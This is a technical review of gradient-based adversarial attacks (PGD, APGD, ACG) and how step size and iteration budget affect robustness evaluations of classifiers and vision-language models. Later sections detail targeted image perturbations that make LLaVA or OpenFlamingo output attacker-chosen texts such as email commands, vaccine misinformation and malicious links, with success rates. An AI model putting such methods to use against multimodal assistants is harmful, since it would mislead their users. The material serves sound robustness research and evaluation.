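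There is weaker evidence of a problem with the two CIFAR-100 models in the first and third rows of the table. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024) appears to test the same models, judging by their accuracy on unaltered images. APGD with the CW loss reduced their accuracy to 40.70% and 37.47%, while Doldo and colleagues measured 56.48% and 51.01% with cross-entropy. Some of this difference of 14 to 16 points could come from the loss, but the same change of loss came with a difference of only 1.7 and 4.6 points on the other two CIFAR-100 models.

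Doldo and colleagues don't discuss the conflict with the 2020 figure, so any explanation is conjecture. The step-size rule is an unlikely cause. If APGD never halved its step, it would be PGD with momentum and a step of 2ε, and Croce and Hein found that Carmon2019 keeps 61.84% accuracy under that attack. A general mistake in preparing the images is also unlikely, because it should have affected all seven models. XCiT-L12 gives a normal result on CIFAR-100 and an 11-point difference on CIFAR-10. An error in connecting particular models to the AutoAttack code would fit this pattern better, but nothing in the paper confirms it.

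Until someone reproduces the four large differences, they are poor evidence that PGD is stronger. The CIFAR-10 version of XCiT-L12 has no second measurement for comparison, but its difference is suspicious because it is about as large as the others. The three remaining models show no clear winner, which is reasonable for two attacks that typically differ by a fraction of a point.

Doldo and colleagues also object to the design of the 2020 comparison. Fixed-step PGD can get stuck repeating the same few points, which wastes the rest of the run. They argue that a fair test would let PGD restart from a new random point as soon as this happens, instead of finishing the 100 iterations. The objection is sound in principle, but the effect in their own data is small. With the same total of 500 iterations, restarting this way lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points compared with a single run,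 and raised it very slightly on two models. On Carmon2019, robust accuracy was 61.92% with these restarts, no better than the 61.86% that Croce and Hein had obtained with five ordinary runs.

### Results on vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a text prompt and produce text, such as a caption or an answer to a question. Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, attacked the images given to several such models. They were studying the models' design and had no attack of their own to promote. They measured caption quality with CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption matches captions written by people, so a stronger attack should give a lower score.

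At ε = 8/255, APGD lowered the caption scores more than PGD did on every model. For example, a model with the CLIP image encoder at a resolution of 224 pixels scored 116.35 on unaltered images from the COCO collection, 13.36 under PGD and 6.32 under APGD. With the 336-pixel version of CLIP, however, PGD did better at the other two radii:

| ε | PGD, COCO captions | APGD, COCO captions |
|---|---|---|
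| 4/255 | 18.54 | 30.20 |
| 8/255 | 22.84 | 12.54 |
| 16/255 | 10.08 | 13.88 |

These numbers are hard to interpret. Both attacks ran for 100 iterations, but the paper does not give PGD's step size or the number of restarts, so the total budgets may differ. Unexpectedly, PGD did worse at 8/255 than at 4/255, and APGD did worse at 16/255 than at 8/255, even though the larger radius allows every image that the smaller one does. This can happen with imperfect attacks, especially because they raise the model's loss instead of lowering the CIDEr score directly.

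The reversals may also come from a copying error. At 4/255, the paper lists identical PGD results on all six tasks for two models of different sizes. For the larger model, the results under the one-step FGSM attack are identical to those on unaltered images. At 16/255, some values listed under PGD for one model appear under APGD for the other. The reversals at these radii are therefore weak evidence.

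PGD also did better in a different test on the larger model, LLaVA-13B, at ε = 8/255, in which Bhagwatkar and colleagues gave the model the altered images with a changed prompt. With a random sentence in front of the original prompt, the caption score was 106.71 for the PGD images and 111.13 for the APGD images, compared with 14.60 and 6.98 with the original prompt alone. This test measures how well an altered image still works when the prompt changes, which is a different property from the strength of the attack. On the smaller LLaVA-7B, APGD did better with every changed prompt.

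### Changing the direction of the step

A better step-size rule has limited benefit if the step points in an unhelpful direction. Under l∞, PGD and APGD both use only the sign of each gradient entry and discard its magnitude. Yang, Chen and colleagues (*Rethinking PGD Attack*, 2023) tried to use the magnitudes in an attack called raw gradient descent (RGD).

Simply removing the sign function from PGD made the attack worse. On a CIFAR-10 model at seven iterations, robust accuracy rose from 43.19% to 44.54%. Yang and colleagues blame the projection. Once a pixel value has reached the edge of its range, PGD cuts off any further movement outwards, so the attack no longer records how strongly the gradient had been pushing that value. RGD keeps a second, unclipped copy δ of the change to the image:

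δ(k+1) = δ(k) + η · ∇L(x + clip(δ(k)), y)

Here clip limits each entry to the range from −ε to ε. The model receives only the clipped change, but the unclipped copy can go far beyond this range. So if earlier gradients pushed a value strongly to the edge, a weak opposing gradient can't immediately pull it back.

On the same model, RGD reached 42.88%, 0.31 points below PGD. It matched or beat PGD in all 19 combinations of model and radius, by at most 1.15 points. Yang and colleagues tuned fixed step sizes for both attacks. RGD does not use APGD's step-size rule, and these seven-iteration tests against PGD do not show how it would compare with APGD.

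The Auto Conjugate Gradient attack (ACG), which Yamamura and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives a more direct comparison. It keeps APGD's initial step of 2ε, its checkpoints and both halving rules, but replaces the gradient and the momentum term by a new direction s:

s(k) = g(k) + β(k) · s(k−1)

x(k+1) = P(x(k) + η · sign s(k))

Here g(k) is the gradient at the current point. The coefficient β(k) depends on how the gradient has changed since the previous point:

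β(k) = ⟨−g(k), y(k−1)⟩ / ⟨s(k−1), y(k−1)⟩, with y(k−1) = g(k−1) − g(k)

The angle brackets denote the inner product, the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The formula comes from the conjugate gradient method, which is used to solve systems of equations. If the denominator is zero, ACG sets β to zero and follows the gradient alone.

For example, suppose the gradient for two pixel values is (0.2, −0.5), the previous direction was (−1, −1) and β is 0.4. The new direction is (−0.2, −0.9), so ACG lowers both values, whereas PGD would have raised the first. ACG can therefore keep moving a value against its current gradient, which helps it leave the area around a local maximum.

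Yamamura and colleagues compared ACG with APGD on 64 models from RobustBench, using the CW loss and five runs of 100 iterations for each attack. ACG succeeded on more images for 63 of the models. The median gain was a little under half a percentage point. A single run of ACG did at least as well as five runs of APGD on about three-quarters of the models. The two attacks took about the same time per iteration.

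The largest gain was on a CIFAR-10 model by Ding and colleagues, where robust accuracy fell from 50.33% with APGD to 44.23% with ACG. Yamamura and colleagues used this model to test when ACG's new direction helps. Almost all of the benefit came early in the search, while the step size was 2ε, which is large enough to cross the ball. Accuracy still fell to 44.23% when the attack used the new direction only during this phase and the ordinary gradient afterwards. It fell only to 49.15% when the attack started with the gradient and switched to the new direction after the step size was first halved.

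ACG also switches between wrong classes more often than APGD. On CIFAR-10, the strongest rival class in the CW loss changed at least once during the search for 42.47% of images under ACG, but for only 1.36% under APGD. Of the images that only ACG broke, 96.14% had different final target classes under the two attacks. APGD seems to rarely switch from the wrong class it targets at the start, even when another would be easier to reach.

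AutoAttack deals with this weakness differently, by running targeted APGD against nine wrong classes in turn. On the model by Ding and colleagues, targeted APGD left 41.74% of images correctly classified in Croce and Hein's tests, less than ACG's 44.23%. On Carmon2019, the figures were 59.54% for targeted APGD and 59.97% for ACG. The targeted attack had a larger budget, with 900 iterations to ACG's 500. Even so, the results suggest that ACG would add less to a full AutoAttack evaluation than its advantage over untargeted APGD implies.

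In 2024, Yamamura and colleagues modified ACG again. Their version, ReACG, recalculates β from gradients scaled to length one when its original value is so large that the search would mostly repeat its previous direction. With the CW loss, ReACG beat APGD on 27 of 30 models. The three exceptions were models by Bai and colleagues that each combine two networks, and APGD led by only 0.01 points on one of them. On the ten ImageNet models, ReACG led APGD by 0.46 to 0.96 points, and ACG alone accounted for most of that gain.

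ReACG also moves the first checkpoint from 22% of the iteration budget to 43%, which roughly doubles the time before the attack can first reduce its step size. Yamamura and colleagues found this schedule with an automatic search on five CIFAR-10 models. Even on those five models, replacing APGD's original checkpoints with the new schedule changed robust accuracy under ReACG by at most 0.21 points.

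## The initial step size, and why a smaller one can find more

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the range in which a pixel value may move, and can only shrink it from there. Some later users start at ε instead, because they found the attack stronger that way. The argument for a smaller start has four premises:

1. Under l∞, a step of 2ε sends every pixel value with a non-zero gradient to an edge of its range.
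2. Only APGD's averaging with earlier positions reaches points inside the ball, and it reaches them in large jumps.
3. The checkpoint schedule keeps the step large for more than half of the budget.
4. Some adversarial examples lie where only smaller steps will lead.

The first three premises follow from the algorithm. The last depends on the model under attack, so only experiments can settle it.

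### What a step of 2ε does to a pixel

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the range from ε below to ε above a pixel's original value. Wherever the current value lies in that range, adding or subtracting 2ε takes it to the edge or beyond, and projection puts it exactly on the edge. The size of the gradient makes no difference. The trial point is therefore a corner of the allowed region, except in any values whose gradient is zero. A larger step would give the same trial points, so 2ε is the largest useful step size.

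APGD then averages. Its update rule simplifies to

x(k+1) = P(0.75 · z(k+1) + 0.5 · x(k) − 0.25 · x(k−1))

where z(k+1) is the trial point. A value at its upper edge stays there as long as the gradient keeps pointing up. If the gradient flips, the value jumps from +ε to −0.5ε. The next step takes it either to −ε or back to 0.25ε, depending on the sign of the new gradient. With a step of ε/4, the same flip would move the value by only 0.19ε.

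When the step is halved to ε, a value goes to an edge only if it is at its original level or the gradient pushes it further away from that level. If the gradient pushes it back toward that level, the trial point lies inside the range. For example, a value at +ε with a downward gradient gets a trial point at its original level.

The l2 ball has no corners, but a step of length 2ε from anywhere in it still ends on or outside its surface, so projection puts the trial point on the surface (ignoring the limits on pixel values). That point can lie in any direction from the original image, so the search is less restricted than under l∞.

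### How long the large steps last

APGD can halve its step only at checkpoints, which come after 22%, 41% and 57% of the iteration budget and become more frequent after that. Even if it halves the step at every checkpoint, a run that starts at 2ε takes no step below ε/2 in the first 57% of its iterations. The table shows how the initial step size, η(0), affects the time available for small steps.

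| Initial step size | Largest share of the budget at ε/4 or below | Iterations at ε/4 or below, N = 100 | Budget that gives as many from a 2ε start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2ε | 43% | 43 | 100 |
| ε | 59% | 59 | 137 |
| ε/2 | 78% | 78 | 181 |
| ε/4 | 100% | 100 | 233 |

The first three percentages are maxima, because APGD keeps its step size when enough steps raise the loss. The last column shows that a smaller initial step size partly substitutes for a larger budget. Starting at ε and running 100 iterations gives the same number of small steps as starting at 2ε and running 137, but it gives up some of the wide search at the beginning.

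A smaller initial step also lowers the smallest possible step. Eight halvings reduce the usual initial step of 2ε to ε/128, an initial step of ε to ε/256, and one of ε/4 to ε/1,024.

### One pixel, five step sizes

Suppose one pixel value may move by up to 8 brightness levels in either direction, and the attack starts at 0. The loss is highest at +5 and falls off equally on both sides.

With a step of 16, which is 2ε, the value goes to 8. The gradient there points down, so the trial point is −8, and averaging gives 0.75 · (−8) + 0.5 · 8 − 0.25 · 0 = −2. The next trial point is 8, which gives 6 − 1 − 2 = 3. The gradient still points up at 3, so the value overshoots to 8 again. Smaller steps behave differently:

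| Step size | First five values | Closest distance to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (2ε) | 8, −2, 3, 8, −2.75 | 2 |
| 8 (ε) | 8, 4, 6, 0.5, 4.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 (ε/2) | 4, 8, 6, 2.5, 4.625 | 0.375 |
| 2 (ε/4) | 2, 4, 6, 5, 4.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 (ε/16) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 2.5 |

With a step of 2, the search hits the peak exactly only because the peak happens to lie on its path. The largest step is a poor fit for this loss, though. With it, the search settles into a cycle of roughly 8, −2.7 and 2.7, and never gets closer to the peak than its third value.

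APGD still finds the peak, but starting at 2ε delays it by about 20 iterations. In a run of 100 iterations, it halves the step at the first checkpoint, returns to 3, and reaches 5.5 at iteration 24.

A large initial step can also find a higher peak that a smaller one would miss. If this loss had a second, much higher peak at −7, with a valley between the two at −1, a search with a step of 2 would still follow the gradient from 0 to the peak at 5 and stay near it. With a step of 16, the search would visit 8, then −2, across the valley, and then −8. APGD would store −8 as its best point and continue from there after first halving the step size.

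### Evidence from fixed-step attacks

In theory, the inside of the l∞ ball may matter little, because a loss that is linear or convex across the ball is highest at a corner. A smooth loss also looks more linear as the ball gets smaller, so a small ε is not in itself a reason to use a smaller multiple of ε as the step. Small steps might still help the search reach the right corner, because the search recomputes the gradient several times before a pixel value has crossed its range.

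Croce and Hein's tests of fixed-step PGD let us separate these effects. With a step of 2ε, plain PGD moves only between corners, except for values with zero gradient. Adding APGD's momentum lets it reach the inside of the ball, and reducing the step to ε/4 keeps its steps small throughout. The table shows robust accuracy with the cross-entropy loss, after five runs of 100 iterations.

| Model | Plain PGD, 2ε | Momentum, 2ε | Momentum, ε/4 | APGD |
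|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 46.46% | 44.99% | 44.81% | 44.56% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 53.30% | 51.85% | 51.87% | 51.52% |
| Ding and colleagues, MNIST | 95.96% | 95.43% | 93.53% | 93.51% |
| Jang and colleagues, MNIST | 95.34% | 94.47% | 92.47% | 92.45% |

The two CIFAR-10 models are typical. Across the ten with the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, adding momentum with a step size of 2ε lowered robust accuracy by 1.1 points on average. Also reducing the step size to ε/4 lowered it by only another 0.06 points. Staying on the corners therefore weakens the attack, but momentum recovers nearly all of the lost strength, even though it moves the pixel values in large jumps.

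On the two MNIST models, the smaller step clearly finds more adversarial examples, with gains of 1.9 and 2.0 points. APGD starts at 2ε on these models too, but it ends within 0.02 points of the attack that took small steps from the start, because its halving rule made up for the large initial step within 100 iterations.

The ACG attack by Yamamura and colleagues was stronger than APGD on nearly every model, and it gives another reason not to attribute the larger step's weaker results to the corners. ACG also starts with a step size of 2ε but doesn't average positions, so until it first halves the step, it moves every pixel value with a non-zero search direction to an edge of its allowed range. On these models, its choice of direction evidently matters more than reaching the points between the corners.

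### Tuned step schedules

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes two common alternatives to APGD's rule for shrinking the step. One divides the step by ten at two points in the run, and the other lowers it from 2ε to zero along a cosine curve. In the usual form of that curve, the step is at ε/4 or below for only the last 23% of the budget, about half the largest share possible with APGD. The cosine schedule also doesn't depend on the search's progress, so it shrinks the step even when the loss is rising steadily.

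The most informative tuning experiment is the automatic search for ReACG's checkpoints, which did not change the initial step size. Yamamura and colleagues published results on five CIFAR-10 models for APGD's schedule and five alternatives, which differ greatly in how many iterations they allow at small step sizes. One puts the first checkpoint at 69% of the budget and allows at most 21% of the iterations at ε/4 or below, while another allows up to 51%.

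These differences hardly affected robust accuracy, which varied by at most 0.26 percentage points across the six schedules for any one model and loss. The largest variation was on a model by Gowal and colleagues with the DLR loss, where robust accuracy was 59.67% with APGD's schedule and 59.41% with the schedule that had the fewest small steps. ReACG's schedule spends at most 30% of the budget on step sizes of ε/4 or below, so it favors larger steps, which is the opposite of starting with a smaller one.

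The experiment is limited evidence about APGD because ReACG uses a different search direction, and because the automatic search selected the published schedules for their good results, so a poor schedule would not appear among them. It does show that attacks can do well on these classifiers while spending very different amounts of time on small steps.

An older attack draws its step sizes at random instead of using a single value. *WITCHcraft* (2019) compared 40 iterations of this method with 40 of ordinary PGD on the public CIFAR-10 model by Madry and colleagues. Tuning the fixed step made PGD stronger than in Madry's own results. Random steps did at least as well as fixed ones, except when the average step was very small. Random steps averaging 3 brightness levels, or 0.375ε at the usual radius of 8 levels, gave the best result. On a robust MNIST model, every setting of the random method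 beat every setting of PGD. Part of the benefit of a smaller step may therefore come from varying it, which APGD does only at checkpoints.

Yang and colleagues replaced only the first two steps of an APGD run with RGD, their attack that uses the size of each gradient entry as well as its sign, and tuned the step size for those two steps. Robust accuracy after two steps was lower than with APGD's own start, so APGD's first two steps are not the best available for an attack that stops there. A run of 100 iterations could make up the difference in its remaining 98 steps. The change also affected both the direction and the length of the steps, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of η(0).

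### Attacks that need an exact sentence

The most direct support for a smaller initial step comes from attacks on vision-language models. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) attacked OpenFlamingo, an open-source model that captions images and answers questions about them. They lowered APGD's initial step from 2ε to ε because they had observed that this "increases the attack strength". They don't report the size of the improvement or the number of images behind it.

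Their targeted attack is a more demanding search than fooling a classifier. The attacker chooses a sentence and looks for an image that makes the model output it exactly. The attack minimises

−Σ log p(ŷ_l | ŷ_1, …, ŷ_(l−1), image)

where ŷ_1, ŷ_2 and so on are the tokens, or pieces of words, that make up the chosen sentence. The attack counts as successful only if the output contains the whole sentence. An image that gets most of the tokens right still fails. A classifier attack, by contrast, succeeds as soon as any wrong class overtakes the correct one.

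Longer sentences are harder to produce. At ε = 1/255, without example images in the prompt, the attack produced "Please reset your password" for 51.66% of images but "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" for only 4.00%. At ε = 4/255, the rates rose to 100% and 83.80%. If few points in the ball produce the whole sentence, a search that changes thousands of pixel values by large amounts could easily jump past them, which would explain why a smaller step helped. But all of these runs started with a step size of ε, so they don't test how well a 2ε start would have done.

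*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses the same initial step for its untargeted attacks, which are meant to make captions and answers as bad as possible. It cites the same group's earlier paper for this choice and does not test it again, so it adds no independent evidence. It doesn't give an initial step size for its targeted attacks, although these aim for an exact sentence, the goal for which a smaller start seems most useful.

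Other changes to the attack had large measured effects. Schlarmann and colleagues compared the 2023 attack with a new sequence of attacks that, among other changes, tries each of an image's five reference captions in turn. On OpenFlamingo with a robust image encoder, at ε = 2/255, the CIDEr caption score fell from 67.9 under the 2023 attack to 30.4 under the new sequence. Both use an initial step of ε, so the initial step size can't account for the difference.

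A controlled test of η(0) would run APGD with different initial step sizes while keeping the images, starting points, loss and budget fixed. None of the papers by Croce and Hein, Schlarmann and Hein, Schlarmann and colleagues, or Yamamura and colleagues reports such a test. The claim that ε works better than 2ε on vision-language models is therefore supported only by one group's observation and a plausible mechanism. The test would be easy to run, since it changes one constant in the code, but it would need many images, because with 100 images and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of each measured rate is five percentage points.

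### Models on which the largest step wins

On some classifiers, a smaller step makes the attack much weaker. These models show signs of gradient masking, which means that adversarial examples exist but the gradients are a poor guide to finding them. The table gives Croce and Hein's results for five CIFAR-10 models with the cross-entropy loss, alongside AutoAttack's results for comparison.

| Model | Plain PGD, 2ε | Momentum, 2ε | Momentum, ε/4 | APGD | AutoAttack |
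|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang | 57.31% | 61.15% | 66.50% | 62.03% | 36.64% |
| Zhang and Xu | 62.52% | 68.88% | 71.48% | 69.36% | 36.45% |
| Kim and Wang | 51.29% | 54.17% | 58.23% | 54.80% | 34.22% |
| Wang and Zhang, first model | 54.96% | 56.89% | 60.66% | 57.19% | 29.35% |
| Wang and Zhang, second model | 61.03% | 67.71% | 69.06% | 67.77% | 26.93% |

The usual order is reversed. Plain PGD, which jumps from corner to corner, does best on all five. Momentum makes it weaker, and a smaller step makes it weaker still. Croce and Hein suggest that PGD with such a large step works as an "informed random search", which suits a loss that ordinary gradient steps can't climb.

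APGD does slightly worse each time than momentum with a fixed step of 2ε, and its later, smaller steps seem not to have helped on these models. Starting at ε or ε/4 would probably move its results towards those in the ε/4 column, which are 1 to 5 points higher. This is an inference from fixed-step attacks, but the pattern is the same on all five models.

The effect can be larger with another loss. On the first model by Wang and Zhang, plain PGD with the DLR loss left 61.40% of images correctly classified with a step of ε/10, and 38.23% with 2ε. AutoAttack left only 29.35%, so even with the best of these step sizes, PGD overestimated the model's robustness by almost nine percentage points.

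### Steps that are too small

A step can also be too small for the attack to reach the edge of the ball. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran into this problem with fixed-step PGD on classifiers for cybersecurity data. The inputs are tables of features, such as the properties of a web address, rescaled so that each feature has a standard deviation of 1. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, or 0.10 in total, while ε went up to 0.30. The one-step FGSM attack lowered accuracy more. Averaged over the radii, the phishing classifier's accuracy was 0.725 under PGD and 0.610 under FGSM. On network traffic, accuracy was 0.733 under PGD and 0.692 under FGSM.

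Rajhans and Khawarev conclude from a step-size test that this odd ranking is an artefact of PGD's settings on rescaled tabular data. PGD's small total step length explains at least part of it. Ten steps of 0.01 can change a feature by at most 0.1, so PGD ran the same attack at every radius above 0.1. FGSM moved each feature to the limit, which would have taken PGD at least 30 steps at ε = 0.30.

APGD with its usual initial step size can't fail in this way, because the step grows with ε. A user who lowers η(0) has to check how far the steps can move a pixel in total. With N = 100 and a halving at every checkpoint, the step sizes in a run add up to about 38 times the initial step. A pixel value can then cross its full range of 2ε only if η(0) is at least about ε/19. An initial step of ε/4 is well above this limit, but one of ε/100 is too small to move a pixel from its original value to the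 edge of the range. A larger iteration budget lowers the limit in proportion.

Numerical precision also limits how small a step can usefully be. Schlarmann and colleagues ran the first attacks in their sequence at half precision, where numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart. At ε = 2/255, this spacing is ε/16. If the model receives the image at half precision, a step much smaller than this may leave the brighter pixel values unchanged. With a smaller η(0), more of the run uses steps this small. They ran their final attack at single precision, which they found was stronger but took more compute.

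Saving the result as an ordinary image file has a similar effect, because the file stores only whole brightness levels. At ε = 1/255, each saved value can only equal the original or differ from it by one level. Rounding removes any finer adjustments found with small steps, unless the attacker can pass the unrounded values directly to the model.

### Starting with a larger ball

Croce and Hein introduced a related technique in *Mind the Box* (2021), a paper on attacks under the l1 distance, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The attack starts in a ball of radius 3ε, where adversarial examples are easier to find. It then projects the result onto a ball of radius 2ε and continues from there, then does the same with radius ε. Points from the first two stages may exceed the limit of ε, so only adversarial examples found in the last stage count.

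A smaller initial step gives the search more time to refine a point, while starting with a larger ball can provide a better point to refine. The two could work together, since steps of 2ε are less necessary in the final stage if the search has already explored a larger ball. However, the earlier stages use up part of the iteration budget, and projection can undo their progress if the adversarial points they found lie far outside the final ball.

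### Does tuning defeat the purpose of APGD?

If evaluators tune η(0), they give up APGD's parameter-free design and bring back the risk that a badly chosen step size makes a defence look more robust than it is.

Evaluators can avoid this by running several initial step sizes and taking the worst case for each image. As with random restarts, the measured robust accuracy is still an upper bound, and extra runs can only tighten it. In the fixed-step results, an evaluator who ran both plain PGD at 2ε and PGD with momentum at ε/4 would have covered the better of the two step sizes for Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model and for Zhang and Xu's, without knowing in advance which suited which model.

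Additional runs require more computation, but less than the number of runs suggests, because later runs can skip images that are already misclassified. If the first run leaves 45% of the images correctly classified, two more runs on those images bring the total computation to at most 1.9 times that of the first run. Skipping images saves less computation on a very robust model.

Some of the gain would come from running the attack again. In Croce and Hein's tests on Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, one run of APGD with cross-entropy left 44.75% of images correctly classified, and five runs at the same initial step size left 44.56%. A test of three initial step sizes should therefore use three runs at 2ε as its baseline. Evaluators should choose the set of values before the first run and use it for every model they compare.

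## How success grows with the number of iterations

An evaluator can spend extra iterations on a longer run or on further runs. The literature plots the results as three different curves:

- robust accuracy after k iterations of a single run with budget N
- final robust accuracy of separate runs, each with its own N
- robust accuracy after R restarts, all with the same N

The first two curves coincide for PGD with a fixed step size, because the first 100 steps are the same whether the user asks for 100 iterations or 1,000. They differ for APGD because the iteration budget determines when the step size can fall.

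If the evaluator counts an image as broken from its first adversarial example onwards, the first and third curves can never rise. The second can, because a shorter APGD run can halve its step earlier and may find an adversarial example nearby, while a longer run keeps its large steps for longer and may end up in a different part of the ball. A longer run usually breaks more images in total, but it can miss a few that a shorter one broke.

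### The budget curves of 2020

Croce and Hein tested six budgets, from 25 to 1,000 iterations, and their plot shows the first two curves together. Each APGD line shows the best result so far within one run, and the end points of the six lines show the result for each budget.

Attack success rises more slowly in the longer runs but ends higher. At iteration 25, where the shortest run ends, the longer runs are still behind, so comparing them only at that point would wrongly suggest that a larger budget weakens the attack.

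The fixed-step PGD runs in the same plot level off early unless the step is extremely small. With a step of ε/100, a pixel needs at least 100 iterations to move from its original value to the edge of its range, so the loss keeps rising for longer, but the final result is no better. A curve may still be rising after 100 iterations only because the search is slow.

If raising PGD's budget from 100 to 1,000 iterations doesn't change its success rate, the model may be robust on the remaining images, or the fixed step size may have stopped the search from improving. APGD removes some of this ambiguity because a longer run also gives it more iterations at each smaller step size.

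### When a higher loss breaks no more images

APGD reached the highest loss in all of these comparisons, but Croce and Hein's caption says that it reached the lowest robust accuracy only "almost always". The two measures can rank attacks differently because a higher cross-entropy doesn't always mean that the image is misclassified. With ten classes, a cross-entropy below log 2, or 0.69, means that the correct class has more than half of the probability, so the classification is right. Above log 10, or 2.30, the correct class has less than a tenth, so another class must have more and the classification is wrong. Between these values, either is possible. Extra iterations that raise the loss from 0.9 to 1.2 may therefore leave the classification unchanged, and those that raise it from 3 to 5 don't lower robust accuracy because the image is already misclassified.

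Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, checked several CIFAR-10 models for cases where a failed attack had reached a higher loss than a successful one. On one model, PGD failed on 190 images that an attack by Carlini and Wagner broke, even though PGD's versions of those images had a cross-entropy 0.105 higher on average. For these images, more iterations on the same loss could take the search further from an adversarial example. Liu and colleagues estimate that the problem occurs in 1.5% to 3% of cases, which is more than the gap between APGD and a good fixed step on most models.

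### An exact text at a small radius

The clearest case in which a long run changed the result comes from a vision-language model. In 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open model from 2023, and tried to make it output a text of their choice. They used six texts with 25 images each. An attack succeeded only if the model's output contained the exact text. At ε = 2/255, they compared APGD with 500 and 10,000 iterations:

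| Target text | Successes, N = 500 | Successes, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Command to send an email | 7 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| False warning about vaccines, with a link | 11 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Insult and refusal to answer | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Advice to sell stocks | 19 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Invitation to visit a link | 14 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claim that a person suffers side effects | 13 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
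| All texts | 89 of 150 (59.3%) | 150 of 150 (100%) |

An evaluator who stopped at 500 iterations would have reported that the model withstood two attacks in five. At ε = 4/255, however, all 150 attacks succeeded within 500 iterations.

The texts differ greatly in difficulty. With 25 images per text, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of ten percentage points, so the results of 11, 13 and 14 successes are too close to rank, but the difference between 7 and 25 is far too large to be due to chance. The email command contains punctuation and field names that an ordinary caption never would, and a link contains an arbitrary string of characters. The claim about side effects is plain English, and Schlarmann's team chose images of patients and syringes for it, but the attack still failed on 12 of 25 images.

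Long runs help because the model must get every token of the target text right. As in the attacks on OpenFlamingo, the attack minimises a loss J, the sum of −log p over these tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each. Suppose the model always outputs its most probable token. If J is below log 2, the product of the probabilities exceeds one half, so each probability does too, and the model outputs the whole text. For a text of 20 tokens, this requires a geometric mean probability of about 0.966 per token. The attack can also succeed at a higher J, as long as each target token is the most probable one at its position. If all 20 have a probability of 0.9, J is 2.11 and the attack succeeds. If 19 have a probability of 0.99 and the last has 0.3, while another token has 0.6 at that position, J is only 1.40 but the attack fails.

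The loss can therefore improve for thousands of iterations while the success rate stays at zero, until one last correction completes the text.

A small radius makes the search harder in another way. If the loss is roughly linear across the ball, the attack can reduce it by at most about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so halving ε halves the largest possible reduction. At 4/255, many different images may produce the text, and a rough search can find one. At 2/255, the attack may have to use nearly all of the available change and move each pixel value in a direction that suits every token at once. Small steps help with this, and a longer run allows more of them. With an initial step size of 2ε, APGD can take at most 215 steps of size ε/4 or smaller in 500 iterations, but up to 4,300 in 10,000.

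Results at two budgets don't show how success grows between them, since the 61 failures might have needed 600 iterations or 9,000. Recording when each long run first succeeded wouldn't settle this, because a run with N = 10,000 can't reduce its step size before iteration 2,200.

Schlarmann and colleagues ran the same 10,000-iteration attack on versions of LLaVA with a more robust image encoder, the part that turns the image into numbers for the language model. At ε = 2/255, the attack failed in all 150 trials on each of four encoders. At 4/255, it succeeded in five trials on one encoder, three on another, and none on the two trained for that radius, which they call completely robust. The results show a large improvement over the original model, but the attack needed more than 500 iterations to break many images even without a defence, and it may need even more against a robust encoder.

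### Counting steps until the first success

Another measure is the number of steps an attack needs to first succeed. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, used it to test whether a vision-language model becomes harder to attack when it does more computation while answering. They ran PGD with a fixed step size for at most 100 steps. The updates in fixed-step PGD don't depend on the total budget, so the step at which it first succeeds is also the smallest budget that would have been enough from that starting point.

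The model had to describe one attribute of an object, such as its shape, in a single word, while the attack tried to make it output a particular wrong word. In the defended version, the prompt contained a correct description of the object and an instruction to trust it over the image. Repeating the description gave the model more text to process, which is a crude way of increasing its computation. The table shows the average number of steps over three attributes of four images.

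| Model | ε | No description | Once | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with a robust encoder | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with a robust encoder | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

The robust encoder in the third and fourth rows comes from Schlarmann's team. Delta2's developers used adversarial training both for the image encoder and when teaching the whole model to follow instructions. At 16/255, the attack on Delta2 did not succeed within 100 steps at any level of repetition.

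More computation delayed the attack most on the most robust model, which supports McDonald and colleagues' hypothesis that such defences work better when the model is already robust. Simply including the description caused most of the delay, doubling the number of steps from 25.4 to 50.8. The further increase to 63.2 is not much larger than the standard errors of eight to ten steps, although using the same images at each level of computation makes the comparison somewhat more sensitive than those errors imply.

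A delay of 38 steps is also small compared with the budgets in APGD evaluations. At 64/255, a quarter of the full brightness range, the attack still succeeded against the defended model. Attacks were capped at 100 steps, so the averages don't include any further steps that an attack reaching the cap would have needed.

The first row differs sharply from the LLaVA results at 2/255. With ε eight times as large, the same type of model produced a chosen single word after about six steps. At 2/255, a full sentence or command often took more than 500 iterations. PGD and APGD also differ, but hardly enough to explain so large a gap.

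A second experiment followed the attack's loss for 300 steps at ε = 16/255. The target was a whole sentence, and McDonald's team supplied the beginning of the model's answer. With a prompt that told the model to ignore text in the image, the attack on ordinary LLaVA reduced its loss to 2.9 by step 100 and succeeded by step 300. Between steps 100 and 300, the loss fell from 21.2 to 21.1 on Delta2 and from 9.3 to 7.2 on the LLaVA with the robust encoder.

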